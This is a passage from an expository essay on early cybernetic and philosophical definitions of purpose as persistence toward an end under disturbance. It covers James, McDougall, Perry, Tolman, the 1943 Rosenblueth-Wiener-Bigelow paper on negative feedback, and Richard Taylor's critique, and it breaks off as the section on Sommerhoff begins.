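# Cybernetic definitions of purpose: persistence toward an end under disturbance

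## Persistence as a mark of purpose before cybernetics

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took shape in the 1940s around the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Its early work included several related definitions of purpose. Wiener published one in 1943 with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff offered another in 1950, and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a third in *Design for a Brain* (1952). Taken together, they define a system as having a goal if it keeps reaching the same end when something disturbs it, whether the goal came from evolution, an engineer or chance. Opponents hold that only a being with a stake in its own existence has real purpose.

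Both sides need a neutral word for what they disagree about, and "goal-directed" will serve. It describes anything that tends toward an end state and adjusts to circumstances as it does so, whether or not it has a purpose in some fuller sense.

For half a century before cybernetics, psychologists and philosophers had linked purpose to persistence, mostly when thinking about animals. Their disagreements already contained much of the later argument.

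### The puzzle of future causes

When we explain an act by its purpose, we refer to something that has not happened yet. A swallow flies south to reach a warmer climate, but it arrives weeks after it sets off. Causes come before their effects, so the arrival cannot cause the departure. The bird may also die on the way, and then the arrival that was supposed to explain the flight never happens.

One possible solution is to loosen the idea of a cause, a move the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry examined in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917). He contrasted an older picture, in which a cause is an earlier event that pushes a later one, with a newer picture, in which a law fixes the whole course of events. Since one can calculate backward from the law as easily as forward, the future might seem to determine the past as much as the past determines the future. Perry thought this confused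 the order of inference with the order of events. The speed of a falling body is v = gt, where t is the time since it began to fall. Whether it keeps falling after a given instant makes no difference to its speed at that instant. We can work out the earlier speeds from a later one only because the later speed already depends on how long the body has been falling.

Perry then said that an event happens "for the sake of" a result only if its leading to that result, rather than to some other, helps explain why it happens. A mere tendency toward a result is not enough. A sliding stone tends to come to rest, and its resting state stands out to an onlooker, but that state plays no special part in producing the motion that leads up to it. The same is true of cooling water that tends to freeze, and of growth, if growth is only a movement toward maturity.

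Later writers mostly kept ordinary causation and looked for a present cause that could replace the future end. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, sets out the main options, following the philosopher Ernest Nagel. On the intentional view, the agent's present intention, which represents the end, causes the act. This suits people but not tadpoles, which turn into frogs without intending to. The biologist Ernst Mayr appealed instead to a programme, chiefly genetic, that exists before the process starts and encodes its end point. The systems view, to which Okasha assigns the cybernetic accounts, attributes goal-directedness to the way a system's parts are organised, which lets the system reach its end despite interference.

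### Persistence, plasticity and tenacity

Persistence is the tendency to return to a course toward an end after a perturbation, which is an outside change that pushes something off that course. A wasp flying toward an open pot of jam shows persistence when someone waves it away and it circles back. Plasticity is the tendency to reach the same end from many different starting points. The wasp shows this too, since it finds the jam whether it came in by the window or up from under the table.

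Tenacity, the degree of persistence, has more than one dimension because disturbances differ in size, kind and duration. One wasp might return after twenty waves of the hand but leave for good once someone has kept the lid on for five minutes. Another might wait until the lid comes off but flee from smoke. There may be no single answer to which wasp is more tenacious.

This leaves open how persistence is related to purpose. Persistence may constitute purpose, in which case the wasp's having the jam as a goal is just its being disposed to keep coming back to it. It may be evidence of purpose, from which an observer can infer a goal, perhaps wrongly. Or it may result from purpose, in which case the wasp comes back because it has the jam as a goal.

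Persistence might constitute purpose, be evidence of it, or result from it, and fever illustrates the difference. Doctors treat fever as evidence of infection, and infection causes it, but infection does not consist in a high temperature. Some infections produce no fever, and a drug reaction can produce one without infection. If persistence constitutes purpose, a single purposeless thing that persists in the required way refutes the claim, and so does a single creature that has a purpose and gives up at the first obstacle. The claim that persistence is evidence of purpose can still be true in both cases, because it requires only that persistence be more probable where there is a purpose than where there is none. The larger the ratio between the two probabilities, the stronger the evidence. If persistence results from purpose, purpose must be something other than persistence, since nothing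 causes itself, and anyone who makes this claim has to say what purpose is.

What makes a process goal-directed is easily confused with how we can tell that it is. Nagel objected to Mayr that nobody can observe the programme inside an organism, so our judgements about its goals must rest on its behaviour. Okasha replies that this objection confuses the two. Even if observers always rely on persistence, it may be only a sign that a process is goal-directed.

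### Romeo, the frog and the guinea pig

William James drew the best-known contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage reprinted in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever and never pass round its edge. Romeo approaches Juliet in as straight a line as the filings if nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds a way round. James makes the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising from the bottom of a pail of water lodge inside a water-filled jar inverted over them, although a short descent to the rim would free them. A frog in the same position explores until it finds the rim. The filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block it, whereas Romeo can change his path indefinitely to reach the same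 end.

Romeo and the filings behave alike until something blocks their path, so the test for purpose that James describes is in effect an experiment in which one adds an obstacle and observes the response. James went on to treat the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the criterion for the presence of mind. Persistence is then evidence of a mind, and his frog explores because it wants air.

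In *Psychology* (1912), William McDougall, then at Oxford, used the same contrast to define psychology as the study of behaviour. He thought we recognise behaviour by its striving toward an end. A billiard ball stays where it is until something pushes it, then keeps its direction until its momentum runs out or the cushion deflects it. A guinea pig set down on a lawn runs back to its hole. If a hand pushes it another way, it turns back as soon as the hand is gone. If an obstacle blocks its way, it tries to get round or over until it succeeds or has no energy left.

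McDougall also stated the mark more exactly, as persistent striving in which the animal varies its means when its first movements fail, while external conditions stay the same. This goes a little beyond James. A starfish turned on its back tries one arm movement after another until some of its arms grip the ground. The failure of one movement is enough to prompt another, without any new obstacle. McDougall's nesting bird, by contrast, responds to outside disturbances. It rebuilds its nest if someone destroys it, lays again when eggs disappear, and, if caged at migration time, beats against the bars until it escapes or tires.

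McDougall thought we could understand such cases only by analogy with our own efforts, and that mechanical explanations of them were not at all plausible at the time. He allowed that science might one day explain all apparent purpose mechanically, and he meant his definition to leave the question open. Forty years later Ashby had a far less cautious aim, which was to show that a purely mechanical system can behave adaptively.

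### Divided embryos and equifinality

McDougall extended the comparison to growth. He reported that the embryos of many species can recover their normal proportions and course of development after an experimenter has cut them in half. He saw in this the same persistent tendency toward an end as in a bird rebuilding its nest.

The most famous experiment of this kind was done by the German embryologist Hans Driesch. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux had killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle and left it attached, and the surviving cell had developed into something like half an embryo. This would be expected if each cell were part of a mechanism and had a fixed role in it. In 1891 Driesch shook two-cell sea-urchin embryos until the cells separated. He also expected half-embryos, but separated cells developed into complete larvae, smaller than usual. Driesch later argued that no machine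 could do this, since half a machine is not a smaller working machine. He concluded that a non-mechanical agent, which he called entelechy, guides development.

What Driesch had found is generally called equifinality, which means reaching the same end state from different starts and by different routes. A system's tendency to do this is called plasticity. The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy made "equifinality" a standard term in the 1940s and 1950s, and used it to argue that Driesch's facts do not require an entelechy. His explanation relies on the difference between closed systems and open ones, which exchange matter with their surroundings.

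A simple case shows the idea. Suppose that in a sealed vessel a substance X turns into Y at rate k₁ and Y turns back into X at rate k₂. The reaction settles when the two flows balance, and the final amount of X is then k₂/(k₁ + k₂) times the total amount of X and Y at the start. Begin with half the material and you end with half as much X. Now let X flow in from outside at a constant rate a and break down in proportion to the amount x present, so that dx/dt = a − kx. The solution is

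x(t) = a/k + (x₀ − a/k)e^(−kt)

and the term containing the starting amount x₀ dies away. The system approaches a/k from any beginning. If someone adds or removes some X along the way, it approaches a/k again.

So equifinality is compatible with ordinary chemistry, and Driesch was wrong to infer a special agent from it. The equation does not explain how half an embryo builds a whole gut, which takes much more than a steady concentration. Equifinality is also too broad to define purpose. Water in a basin with the tap running and the drain open can settle at the same level whether the basin started empty or nearly full, and few people would say that reaching that level is the basin's purpose.

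### Perry's thermostat

Perry wanted a stricter criterion than the return to a former state. He started from what he called compensatory adjustment, which in slightly simplified notation is O + E − R = O, where O is the normal state of an organism, E the effect of the environment on it and R the effect of the response. He required the environment to vary independently of the organism, a requirement that Nagel's condition of orthogonality resembles. The organism must also have a reserve of energy for the disturbance to release, and its response must cancel the disturbance. Perry therefore excluded a candle flame bent by a gust, because it regains its shape once the gust has passed but does nothing to counter it.

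Perry's account included the thermostat and the governor of a steam engine. When a house with a furnace and a thermostat grows too cold, a mechanism starts and offsets the loss of heat. Perry called the device's human design "accidental" to the way it works, since a similar device might have arisen naturally. He published this a quarter of a century before Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow explained purpose by negative feedback, the control of behaviour by the difference between the present state and the goal.

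Whether the origin of a goal is accidental in this way is still disputed. A derived purpose is one that a designer or user gave the system. A thermostat, for example, keeps the temperature that the householder chose. An intrinsic purpose is the system's own. On the view called intrinsic grounding, which the philosopher Hans Jonas did much to shape, a purpose is a system's own only if it arises from the activity by which the system maintains its own existence.

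Perry went on to more elaborate adjustments. A growing organism combines its responses with changing circumstances so as to pass through an ordered series of states toward maturity, which it then maintains. A migrating bird leaves before the cold has done it any harm, so that its flight as a whole offsets the winter as a whole although the first wingbeats offset nothing. Perry granted that it would not be nonsense to call all of this purposive, the thermostat included. But he preferred to keep the word for something narrower. In every one of these cases the response follows from the stimulus by a constant rule, E + R = C. Given the rule, the stimulus is enough to explain the response, and the fact that the response produces C explains nothing further. For an act to occur because of its result, the result would have to be what varies, with the act occurring when it leads to that result and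 otherwise not. Perry looked for this in behaviour that the organism can modify, and promised a further paper on "docility", meaning teachableness. (He also called such behaviour "plastic", a different sense from the plasticity defined above.)

Perry argued that persistence is not enough to constitute purpose, however well a system compensates for disturbances. His argument does not depend on consciousness or on who built the machine.

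### Tolman's reply

Edward Chace Tolman, later a leading American behaviourist, encountered this line of thought as a student. In the autobiographical passage in the National Academy of Sciences' *Edward Chace Tolman* (2024), he recalls reading James in his last year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then taking Perry's introductory philosophy course at the Harvard summer school. He published his own account of purpose in 1920.

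In *Instinct and Purpose*, Tolman distinguished two levels in an animal. The lower is a "determining adjustment", an inner condition such as anger or readiness to seek food. It sensitises the animal to a group of "subordinate acts", and which of these occurs at a given moment depends on what the animal happens to meet. His main example was Edward Thorndike's hungry kitten, shut in a cage with food outside. For eight or ten minutes it claws, bites and squeezes, and each movement brings it to another part of the cage, which sets off another movement. Eventually one movement catches a loop of wire or a latch, and the door opens. The kitten then eats, which removes the hunger that had kept these movements going.

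Tolman called this pattern purpose. The adjustment keeps producing acts until the one outcome that can end it occurs. His account also answered the puzzle of how a future outcome could cause present acts, because it places the cause in the present. The kitten's current hunger drives each movement, and the meal matters because it ends the hunger.

Tolman disagreed with Perry about whether purpose requires learning. As Tolman read him, Perry considered the situation purposive because, over repeated trials, the kitten comes to select the successful act and drop the rest. Tolman thought it was purposive even if the kitten never learned anything. He required only that the result end the attempts, whereas Perry required it to affect whether the act occurs, which success can do when it shapes later attempts.

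Tolman inferred a determining adjustment wherever movements vary within a class while the class as a whole persists, and he deliberately left its mechanism open. His scheme is weak because the adjustment is meant to explain persistence, yet persistence is also the main evidence that the adjustment exists. Until someone could say what the adjustment is and find it by other evidence, the explanation added little to the description.

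By 1932 Tolman had added docility to his definition of purpose. A review of his book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* reports that he defined purpose by persistence and docility together, and held that experiments could show both in a Paramecium, a single-celled organism. This definition makes persistence part of what purpose means, rather than only a sign of something behind the behaviour.

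Other behaviourists doubted that "purpose" meant anything of the kind. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), Clark Hull quoted an analogy from his late colleague Albert Weiss. Weiss assumed that every raindrop gets to the ocean somehow, perhaps dripping from leaf to leaf and then running over or under the ground. To say that the drop's purpose is to get to the ocean is to say only that virtually every drop gets there. Raindrops reach the same end from many starting points and by many routes, but they have nothing like a thermostat's mechanism for offsetting a disturbance. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow put a mechanism of that sort at the centre of their definition in 1943.

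## Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow: purpose as control by error

The 1943 definition grew out of a wartime problem in gunnery. If a shell takes ten seconds to reach a plane flying at 150 metres a second, it has to burst 1.5 kilometres ahead of where the plane was when the gun fired. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalls how he and Bigelow tried to build apparatus to predict the plane's course. A pilot flew the plane and a gunner usually pointed the gun, so they needed a description of human action that they could combine with equations for the machinery. They concluded that voluntary action depends heavily on feedback. When we want a movement to follow a pattern, the difference between the pattern and the actual movement acts as a new input, which brings the movement closer to the pattern.

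According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the present state and an intended one. He and Bigelow took the idea to Rosenblueth, who was then at Harvard Medical School. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a seven-page paper, puts the behaviour of torpedoes, amoebas, cats and people into a single classification, with purpose as one of its main divisions.

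### Behaviour from the outside

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow began with a method for studying any object, which was to separate it in thought from its surroundings and study only its output and how the output varies with the input. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. They left the object's internal structure to a different kind of study, which they called functional analysis. They defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, admitted that this was too broad to be useful, and narrowed it by a series of two-way divisions.

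Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow first divided behaviour by its source of energy. In active behaviour the object supplies the energy for its own output, although it may have stored that energy from an earlier input. A thrown stone is passive, because the throw supplies all its energy. A soaring bird is passive too, because it only controls energy that remains in the air around it. Perry had similarly required a reserve of energy for the disturbance to release. Only active behaviour can count as purposeful. A vulture that glides down to a carcass may correct its course the whole way, but insofar as it soars, its flight is passive and so, oddly, cannot count as purposeful.

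Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in time or ..." with some other object or event. A torpedo reaches its goal when it is in the same place as the ship at the same time.

The 'may be interpreted' wording is weak because an observer with enough imagination can interpret almost anything as directed to something. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the problem and appealed to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses that purpose, and the movements follow automatically, without his choosing which muscles to contract or in what order. They wrote that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They thought this explained why physiologists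 had made so little progress with voluntary movement, since stimulating the motor area of the brain activates the pathways to the muscles but doesn't produce a purpose.

This defence departs from Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's own method, which ignores internal organisation. A drinker knows what he wants without watching his hand, and a physiological fact about his brain is a fact about his internal organisation. They conceded that their definition of purposeful behaviour was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful.

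### The torpedo, the clock and the gun

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that every machine has a purpose because somebody built it for something, and they gave three examples. A roulette wheel is designed so that its behaviour has no purpose. A clock is built for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed toward any specific final condition. A gunner may use a gun to hit a target, but hitting the target is not intrinsic to the gun's performance, because the same gun can fire at random. By contrast, they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", and said that engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for such machines.

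"Intrinsic" here means that the machine itself does what is needed to reach the goal. When a gun is fired at a ship, the gunner compares where the shots fall with the ship's position and adjusts his aim. Without him, nothing in the gun connects its firing with the ship. The torpedo carries its own sensor and steering, so if the ship turns, the torpedo follows with nobody at the controls.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" regardless of where its goal came from. The torpedo's purpose is derived, since engineers chose what its sensor would respond to and a crew chose when to launch it. The torpedo also has no stake in the result, and hitting the target destroys it. Jonas later criticised cybernetics from the position of intrinsic grounding, which would require the purpose to arise from the torpedo's keeping itself in existence. The torpedo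 therefore has no purpose of its own in Jonas's sense, which is compatible with its being intrinsically purposeful in the 1943 sense.

The clock is a harder case than Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow allowed. An alarm clock set for seven seems to meet their definition of a goal as worded, because it comes into a definite correlation in time with an event, the arrival of seven o'clock, and rings. A thermostat seems to fail the definition, because it has no final condition and keeps holding the temperature for as long as it has power. The wording suits a torpedo, whose run has an end, better than a device that keeps something steady.

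Unlike the alarm clock, the torpedo and the thermostat correct their errors. At the end of the paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used this difference to define a narrower and more precise concept, teleology. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, meaning by the difference between the object's present state and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose. They admitted that their broader concept of purpose was vague. The common summary that they defined purpose as negative feedback fits only their concept of teleology.

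### A feedback loop with numbers

Engineers also use "feedback" for any return of output as input. In positive feedback, the returned signal adds to the original one, which is why a microphone howls when it is too close to its loudspeaker. In negative feedback, the returned signal opposes the departure from the goal. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of such devices, describes the governor that James Watt invented for the steam engine in 1788. Two metal balls spin on either side of a shaft. When the engine speeds up, they swing outward and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open it.

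Wiener's example is the steering engine of a ship. The helmsman's wheel sets a position for the tiller (the bar that turns the rudder), and a steam engine moves the tiller there. A linkage connects the tiller to the engine's valves, so if friction or another force holds the tiller back, the valves admit more steam on the side that pushes it toward the set position.

A simplified version shows how much of a disturbance such a loop removes. Let x be the number of degrees by which the tiller deviates from the position that the wheel calls for. The set point, the value at which the loop tries to hold x, is then zero. Suppose that a load on the rudder would push the tiller d degrees off if the engine did nothing, and that the engine pushes back by k degrees for every degree of deviation. The tiller comes to rest where

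x = d − kx

and therefore

x = d/(1 + k).

The number k is the gain of the loop. With a load worth 10 degrees and a gain of 9, the tiller rests 1 degree off, so a tenth of the disturbance remains. That 1-degree error drives the engine to offset the other 9 degrees. With a gain of 99, the tiller rests a tenth of a degree off, so a hundredth of the disturbance remains. The error in such a loop never quite vanishes, because without it the engine would stop pushing.

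Persistence is therefore a matter of degree even in the simplest loop. With a gain of 0.1, about 91 per cent of the disturbance gets through. An engine with this gain is controlled by its error, so it meets the 1943 definition of teleology, but someone watching the tiller would hardly notice any resistance. Control by error is a mechanism that produces noticeable persistence when the gain is high enough.

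The error is d/(1 + k) whether a helmsman chose the set point, a bent linkage shifted it, or, in an animal, natural selection fixed it. A loop's resistance to disturbance therefore does not depend on where its set point came from. This supports the view that a goal's origin is irrelevant to whether a system has one, but does not prove it. Someone who thinks that real purpose involves more than resistance to disturbance can accept the algebra and deny that it describes purpose.

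Feedback also protects a system against decay in its own parts. In the 1920s Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, was designing amplifiers for undersea telephone cables. They might have to work on the ocean floor for twenty years without maintenance, while their vacuum tubes weakened every year. In 1927 he realized that he could build in far more amplification than he needed and use negative feedback to cancel most of it. Suppose the tubes amplify a signal 10,000 times and the circuit returns a hundredth of the output to oppose the input. The whole device then amplifies the signal 10,000/(1 + 100), or about 99 times. If the tubes lose half their amplification, the device still amplifies the signal 5,000/(1 + 50), or about 98 times.

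### Overshoot and the trembling hand

More gain reduces the error only if the tiller comes to rest, which the formula assumes. Real corrections take time. Suppose that the steering engine measures the deviation once a second, and each time moves its push a twentieth of the way toward the push that the gain prescribes. With a gain of 9, the deviation falls from 10 degrees to 5.5, then to 3.25, and settles toward 1. With a gain of 99, the first correction swings the tiller past its target to 39.5 degrees on the other side. The next would put it 158.5 degrees off on the original side, which is further than any real tiller can travel. By the formula, this loop should settle at an error of a tenth of a degree, but each correction makes the error about four times as large.

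Engineers describe such a loop as inadequately damped. Rosenblueth and colleagues explain that its feedback has become positive for certain frequencies of oscillation. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the object the way it is already moving, so the oscillation grows. They imagined a machine built to hit a moving light. When the light turns, the machine overshoots, and the larger error makes it turn back harder, until its swings grow so wide that it misses.

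To find out whether the same fault occurs in people, Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether there was an illness in which a patient who tries to pick something up overshoots and goes into an uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was one, called purpose tremor, which often goes with injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. The patient shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. The three men suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

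Wiener paired this with tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis of the nervous system in which feedback is missing because patients lose much of the sense of where their limbs are. Without that sense, a patient cannot pick up a pencil unless he has some substitute, such as watching his hand.

Wiener called the tremor a most significant confirmation of the hypothesis. He and Bigelow had described the symptom before they knew of the disease, which counts in his favour. But the 1943 paper reports no measurement of gain and delay in a patient's nervous system, which would be stronger evidence than a likeness between two oscillations. In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that the simple linear feedbacks of the early work had turned out to be far less simple and far less linear than they had seemed. The steering-engine formula above describes a linear feedback of this kind.

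The patient is also a problem for the definition. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that his purpose will not be fulfilled, so they took him to have one. Yet at the frequency of his tremor the feedback is positive, and teleological behaviour requires negative feedback. They could answer that the hand still travels from the table toward the mouth, so the slower part of the movement remains under control. That may be right, but we can know that the patient means to bring the glass to his mouth without analysing the movement, because he agreed to do it. His purpose explains why he keeps correcting the movement, and he has that purpose even though the corrections prevent him from achieving it.

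### The frog's strike

The 1943 classification further divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. When a snake strikes at a frog, or a frog at a fly, the movement probably ends before a nerve impulse could travel from the retina through the central nervous system to the muscles and modify it. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. As written, this conflicts with their statement just before it that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back".

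Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow may have meant something weaker. They added that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time" to direct the behaviour, and the frog does see the fly before it strikes. On this reading, purposeful behaviour always needs some information about the goal, and feedback behaviour is the special case in which the information keeps arriving during the act. But seeing a target and then launching a fixed movement is not negative feedback as they defined it, because no error controls the movement once it has started. The reading also doesn't fit another of their examples, a machine that someone sets to hit a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. The machine never receives a signal from the light, so it is like the gun, which they had just refused to call intrinsically purposeful.

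Whether the frog persists depends on how much of its behaviour one counts. If someone pulls the fly aside once the tongue is moving, the tongue goes to where the fly was, so the single strike shows no persistence. But over the next few minutes a hungry frog may turn to face the fly again and strike a second time, and over that longer period a miss does affect what the frog does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave no rule for choosing the period of behaviour to classify.

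They divided feedback behaviour in turn into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba simply follows the source to which it reacts. A cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be, which they called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires prediction of a higher order. Both the senses and the nervous system limit prediction. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell indicates distance but not time. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow guessed that rats and dogs cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this might be part of what separates people from other mammals.

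The stone-thrower raises the same difficulty as the frog, because he is classed as an example of feedback behaviour although he can correct nothing once the stone has left his hand. The cat raises a different problem for anyone who hopes to infer a goal from a path. It often does not head for the mouse's present position, so an observer who took that position as the goal would record an error in the cat's heading that the cat was doing nothing to correct. The observer can see the correction only by knowing which quantity the cat is correcting.

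Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow granted that each of their divisions picks out one feature more or less arbitrarily. They cared most that one scheme covered both machines and organisms. Animals are made largely of proteins and machines largely of metal, but the three men counted this as a difference of structure and knew of no qualitative difference that would call for separate methods.

### Behaviour or mechanism

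The 1943 account contains no perturbation test, although it is often grouped with definitions of purpose by persistence. Rosenblueth and colleagues never proposed pushing a system off course to see whether it comes back, as McDougall did with his guinea pig. They came closest when they remarked that continuous feedback works better than a fixed movement, particularly when the goal moves. Five years later Wiener wrote that feedback makes a steering engine's performance "relatively independent of the load". This describes persistence, but he presented it as a result of feedback, not as a definition of purpose.

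Their method still seems to need a test of this kind. Suppose two torpedoes are running at a ship that holds a steady course. One steers by the sound of the ship's propellers. The other has no sensor, and clockwork moves its rudder along a course that an officer worked out in advance. Both hit the ship, perhaps along identical tracks. Someone who watched only these two runs could not tell which torpedo was controlled by its error. If the ship turned, the first torpedo would turn to follow it, while the second would keep to its preset course.

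So an outside observer must create a disturbance or wait for one. The alternative is to open the torpedoes and look for the sensor, but that is functional analysis, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had set aside. If they were defining a pattern of behaviour, purpose is the way a system responds to disturbances, which comes close to saying that persistence constitutes purpose. If they were defining a mechanism, persistence is one of its effects and a sign that it is there.

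Later writers have read the account differently. Pickering stresses that it erased the difference between machines, animals and humans, and could do so only by ignoring what is inside them. The control theorist William T. Powers counted Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow among those who had tried to deal with "inner purposes". He placed them between B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by forces acting on a mechanism, and Abraham Maslow, who explained it by higher motives.

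In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin argues that the input/output analysis common in neuroscience does not apply to any control system with negative feedback. If the steering engine has a gain of 99 and the load is worth 10 degrees, for example, the engine's input is a deviation of 0.1 degrees and its output is a correction of 9.9 degrees. The better the control, the smaller the input and the more exactly the output mirrors the load. An observer might therefore conclude that the engine detects loads and responds to them, when it detects only the position of the tiller.

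The 1943 text supports both a behavioural and a mechanistic reading of purpose. Its opening pages describe a behavioural method, but the phrases "controlled by" and "signals from the goal" refer to what produces the behaviour. The mechanistic reading fits the definition of teleology better, because a device with very low gain meets that definition but shows almost no persistence.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow said less about causes than later writers have claimed. *The Engineering of Purpose* attributes to them the view that present causes have present effects, in a circle, so that no future event has to act on the present. That is a natural way to complete their account, since the error at any moment is a present state and can move a rudder. But they placed causality beyond the scope of their essay and recommended studying purpose without raising it. They argued that teleology had been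 discredited because people took it to require a cause later than its effect. In their usage, the opposite of teleology is non-teleology, and a teleological system can be as deterministic as any other. Wiener did not make much of the word "purpose" afterwards. *The Things We Do* points out that the index of *Cybernetics* lists it only under "purpose tremor".

### The exchange with Richard Taylor

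Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, published the first sustained criticism of the earlier essay after the success of *Cybernetics* had drawn attention to it. He examined its definitions in turn in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950).

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. By this definition, a static object behaves whenever the things around it move, as a boulder does when a hiker walks past. This does little harm to the account of purpose. The boulder supplies no energy, so its behaviour is passive, and the paper sets passive behaviour aside before considering goals.

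Taylor's point about correlation is more serious. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal by means of a "definite correlation" but never defined "correlation". Taylor observed that the word can mean merely that two things stand in some mutual relation or, more exactly, that things of one kind constantly accompany things of another, as the hands of a clock are correlated with each other. He thought they meant the looser sense. But every object always stands in some spatial relation to every other object, so correlation in that sense cannot single out a goal. The word "definite" helps only if someone has already specified which relation matters.

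Taylor also attacked the claim that a system may reach a final condition. If a final condition is just a last state, anything that stops has one, including the sliding stone that Perry had discussed. If it is more than that, the definition has to specify what more. His deepest objection was that one cannot pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run also brings it nearer to the seabed beneath the ship and uses up its fuel, but we say its goal is the ship because we know what torpedoes are for.

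Feedback gives Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow a partial answer. If the ship turns, the torpedo follows it instead of heading for the same patch of seabed, which rules out some candidate goals without appealing to what the designers wanted. Others remain, because a torpedo that steers by sound would also follow a decoy making the same noise, and its behaviour alone does not show whether its goal is the ship or the noise. Taylor's own paraphrase of negative feedback makes the problem worse. He suggested that an object is under such control when the effects of its behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. This paraphrase omits the goal, so it would cover a basin with the tap running and the drain open, where a rising level speeds up the outflow and so slows the rise.

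Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor without Bigelow in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). They complained that there was little if anything in the original paper that Taylor did not emphatically object to. Besides the points above, they listed his criticism of how they distinguished the vague from the general. This distinction matters to their defence because they had admitted to vagueness. A vague term can still have clear cases despite its blurred edges, but a term that is too general applies to everything, so it distinguishes nothing.

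Their main argument used the example of a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being drives it or suitable mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. In either case, the car turns left if the man runs left, and he has to dodge in the same way, so there may be no important difference for predicting the car. But Taylor could accept this and still distinguish the cases, because the question is about the car's behaviour, and he doubted that an analysis of behaviour is an analysis of purpose. A human driver could also have a purpose that his driving does not reveal. For example, he might only want to frighten the man and intend to brake at the last moment.

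They also rebuked Taylor for not saying what he took purpose to be. In a second paper that year he accepted the rebuke, though he did not find it obvious that the omission had weakened his criticisms. He granted that their reply removed some of the difficulties but thought fundamental questions remained. He then explained purpose in terms of desire and belief, crediting the idea to an earlier article by the philosopher C. J. Ducasse, *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, which defended purposive explanation. On this kind of account, an act is purposive if the agent wants a certain result, believes the act will help bring it about, and acts because of both.

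This explains why I may have to watch you for some time to find out what you are after, but do not have to watch myself, a difference that the 1943 definition leaves obscure. Taylor noted it in a footnote. If this difference is real, behaviour is our evidence for other people's purposes, not what those purposes consist in. His account also easily covers a search for something that does not exist, since a person can want and believe in a thing that is not there. Such a search is hard to fit under a definition that requires a correlation with another object.

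Taylor allowed beliefs and desires to be tacit, which made his position harder to defend. He wrote that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. But if a man can believe something without thinking about it, his belief about the chair may be little more than his readiness to sit on it. Rosenblueth and Wiener could then ask why a torpedo's readiness to turn toward a noise is not the same kind of belief. To exclude torpedoes from having beliefs, Taylor would need to explain what a tacit belief is besides a disposition to behave in a certain way.

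He also pointed out that the cybernetic thesis was not new. More than thirty years earlier, Perry had reviewed a view that Taylor thought virtually identical, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among its examples. Perry objected that a constant rule already explains how such devices respond, without reference to the result. The same objection applies to control by error. In the steering engine, the push is always −k times the deviation, so anyone who knows the deviation and the gain k can calculate the push without mentioning where the tiller will end up.

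## Sommerhoff: purpose as directive correlation

Perry's objection rests on the constant rule that links a stimulus to a response. Sommerhoff (1950), in *Analytical biology*, looked for purpose in the fit between a response and the circumstances it must deal with. If a skipper follows a rule for setting his heading by the wind, the rule explains his heading on any given day. But whether the heading suits the wind also depends on how far the wind pushes the boat and where the harbour lies.

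Sommerhoff named this kind of fit "directive correlation" and gave exact conditions for it. Okasha reports that Nagel approved of Sommerhoff's aim, a general account covering people, organisms that have no intentions, and inanimate systems. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had been nearly as ambitious, but their definition of teleology required negative feedback, which Sommerhoff's definition does not mention.

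### The definition

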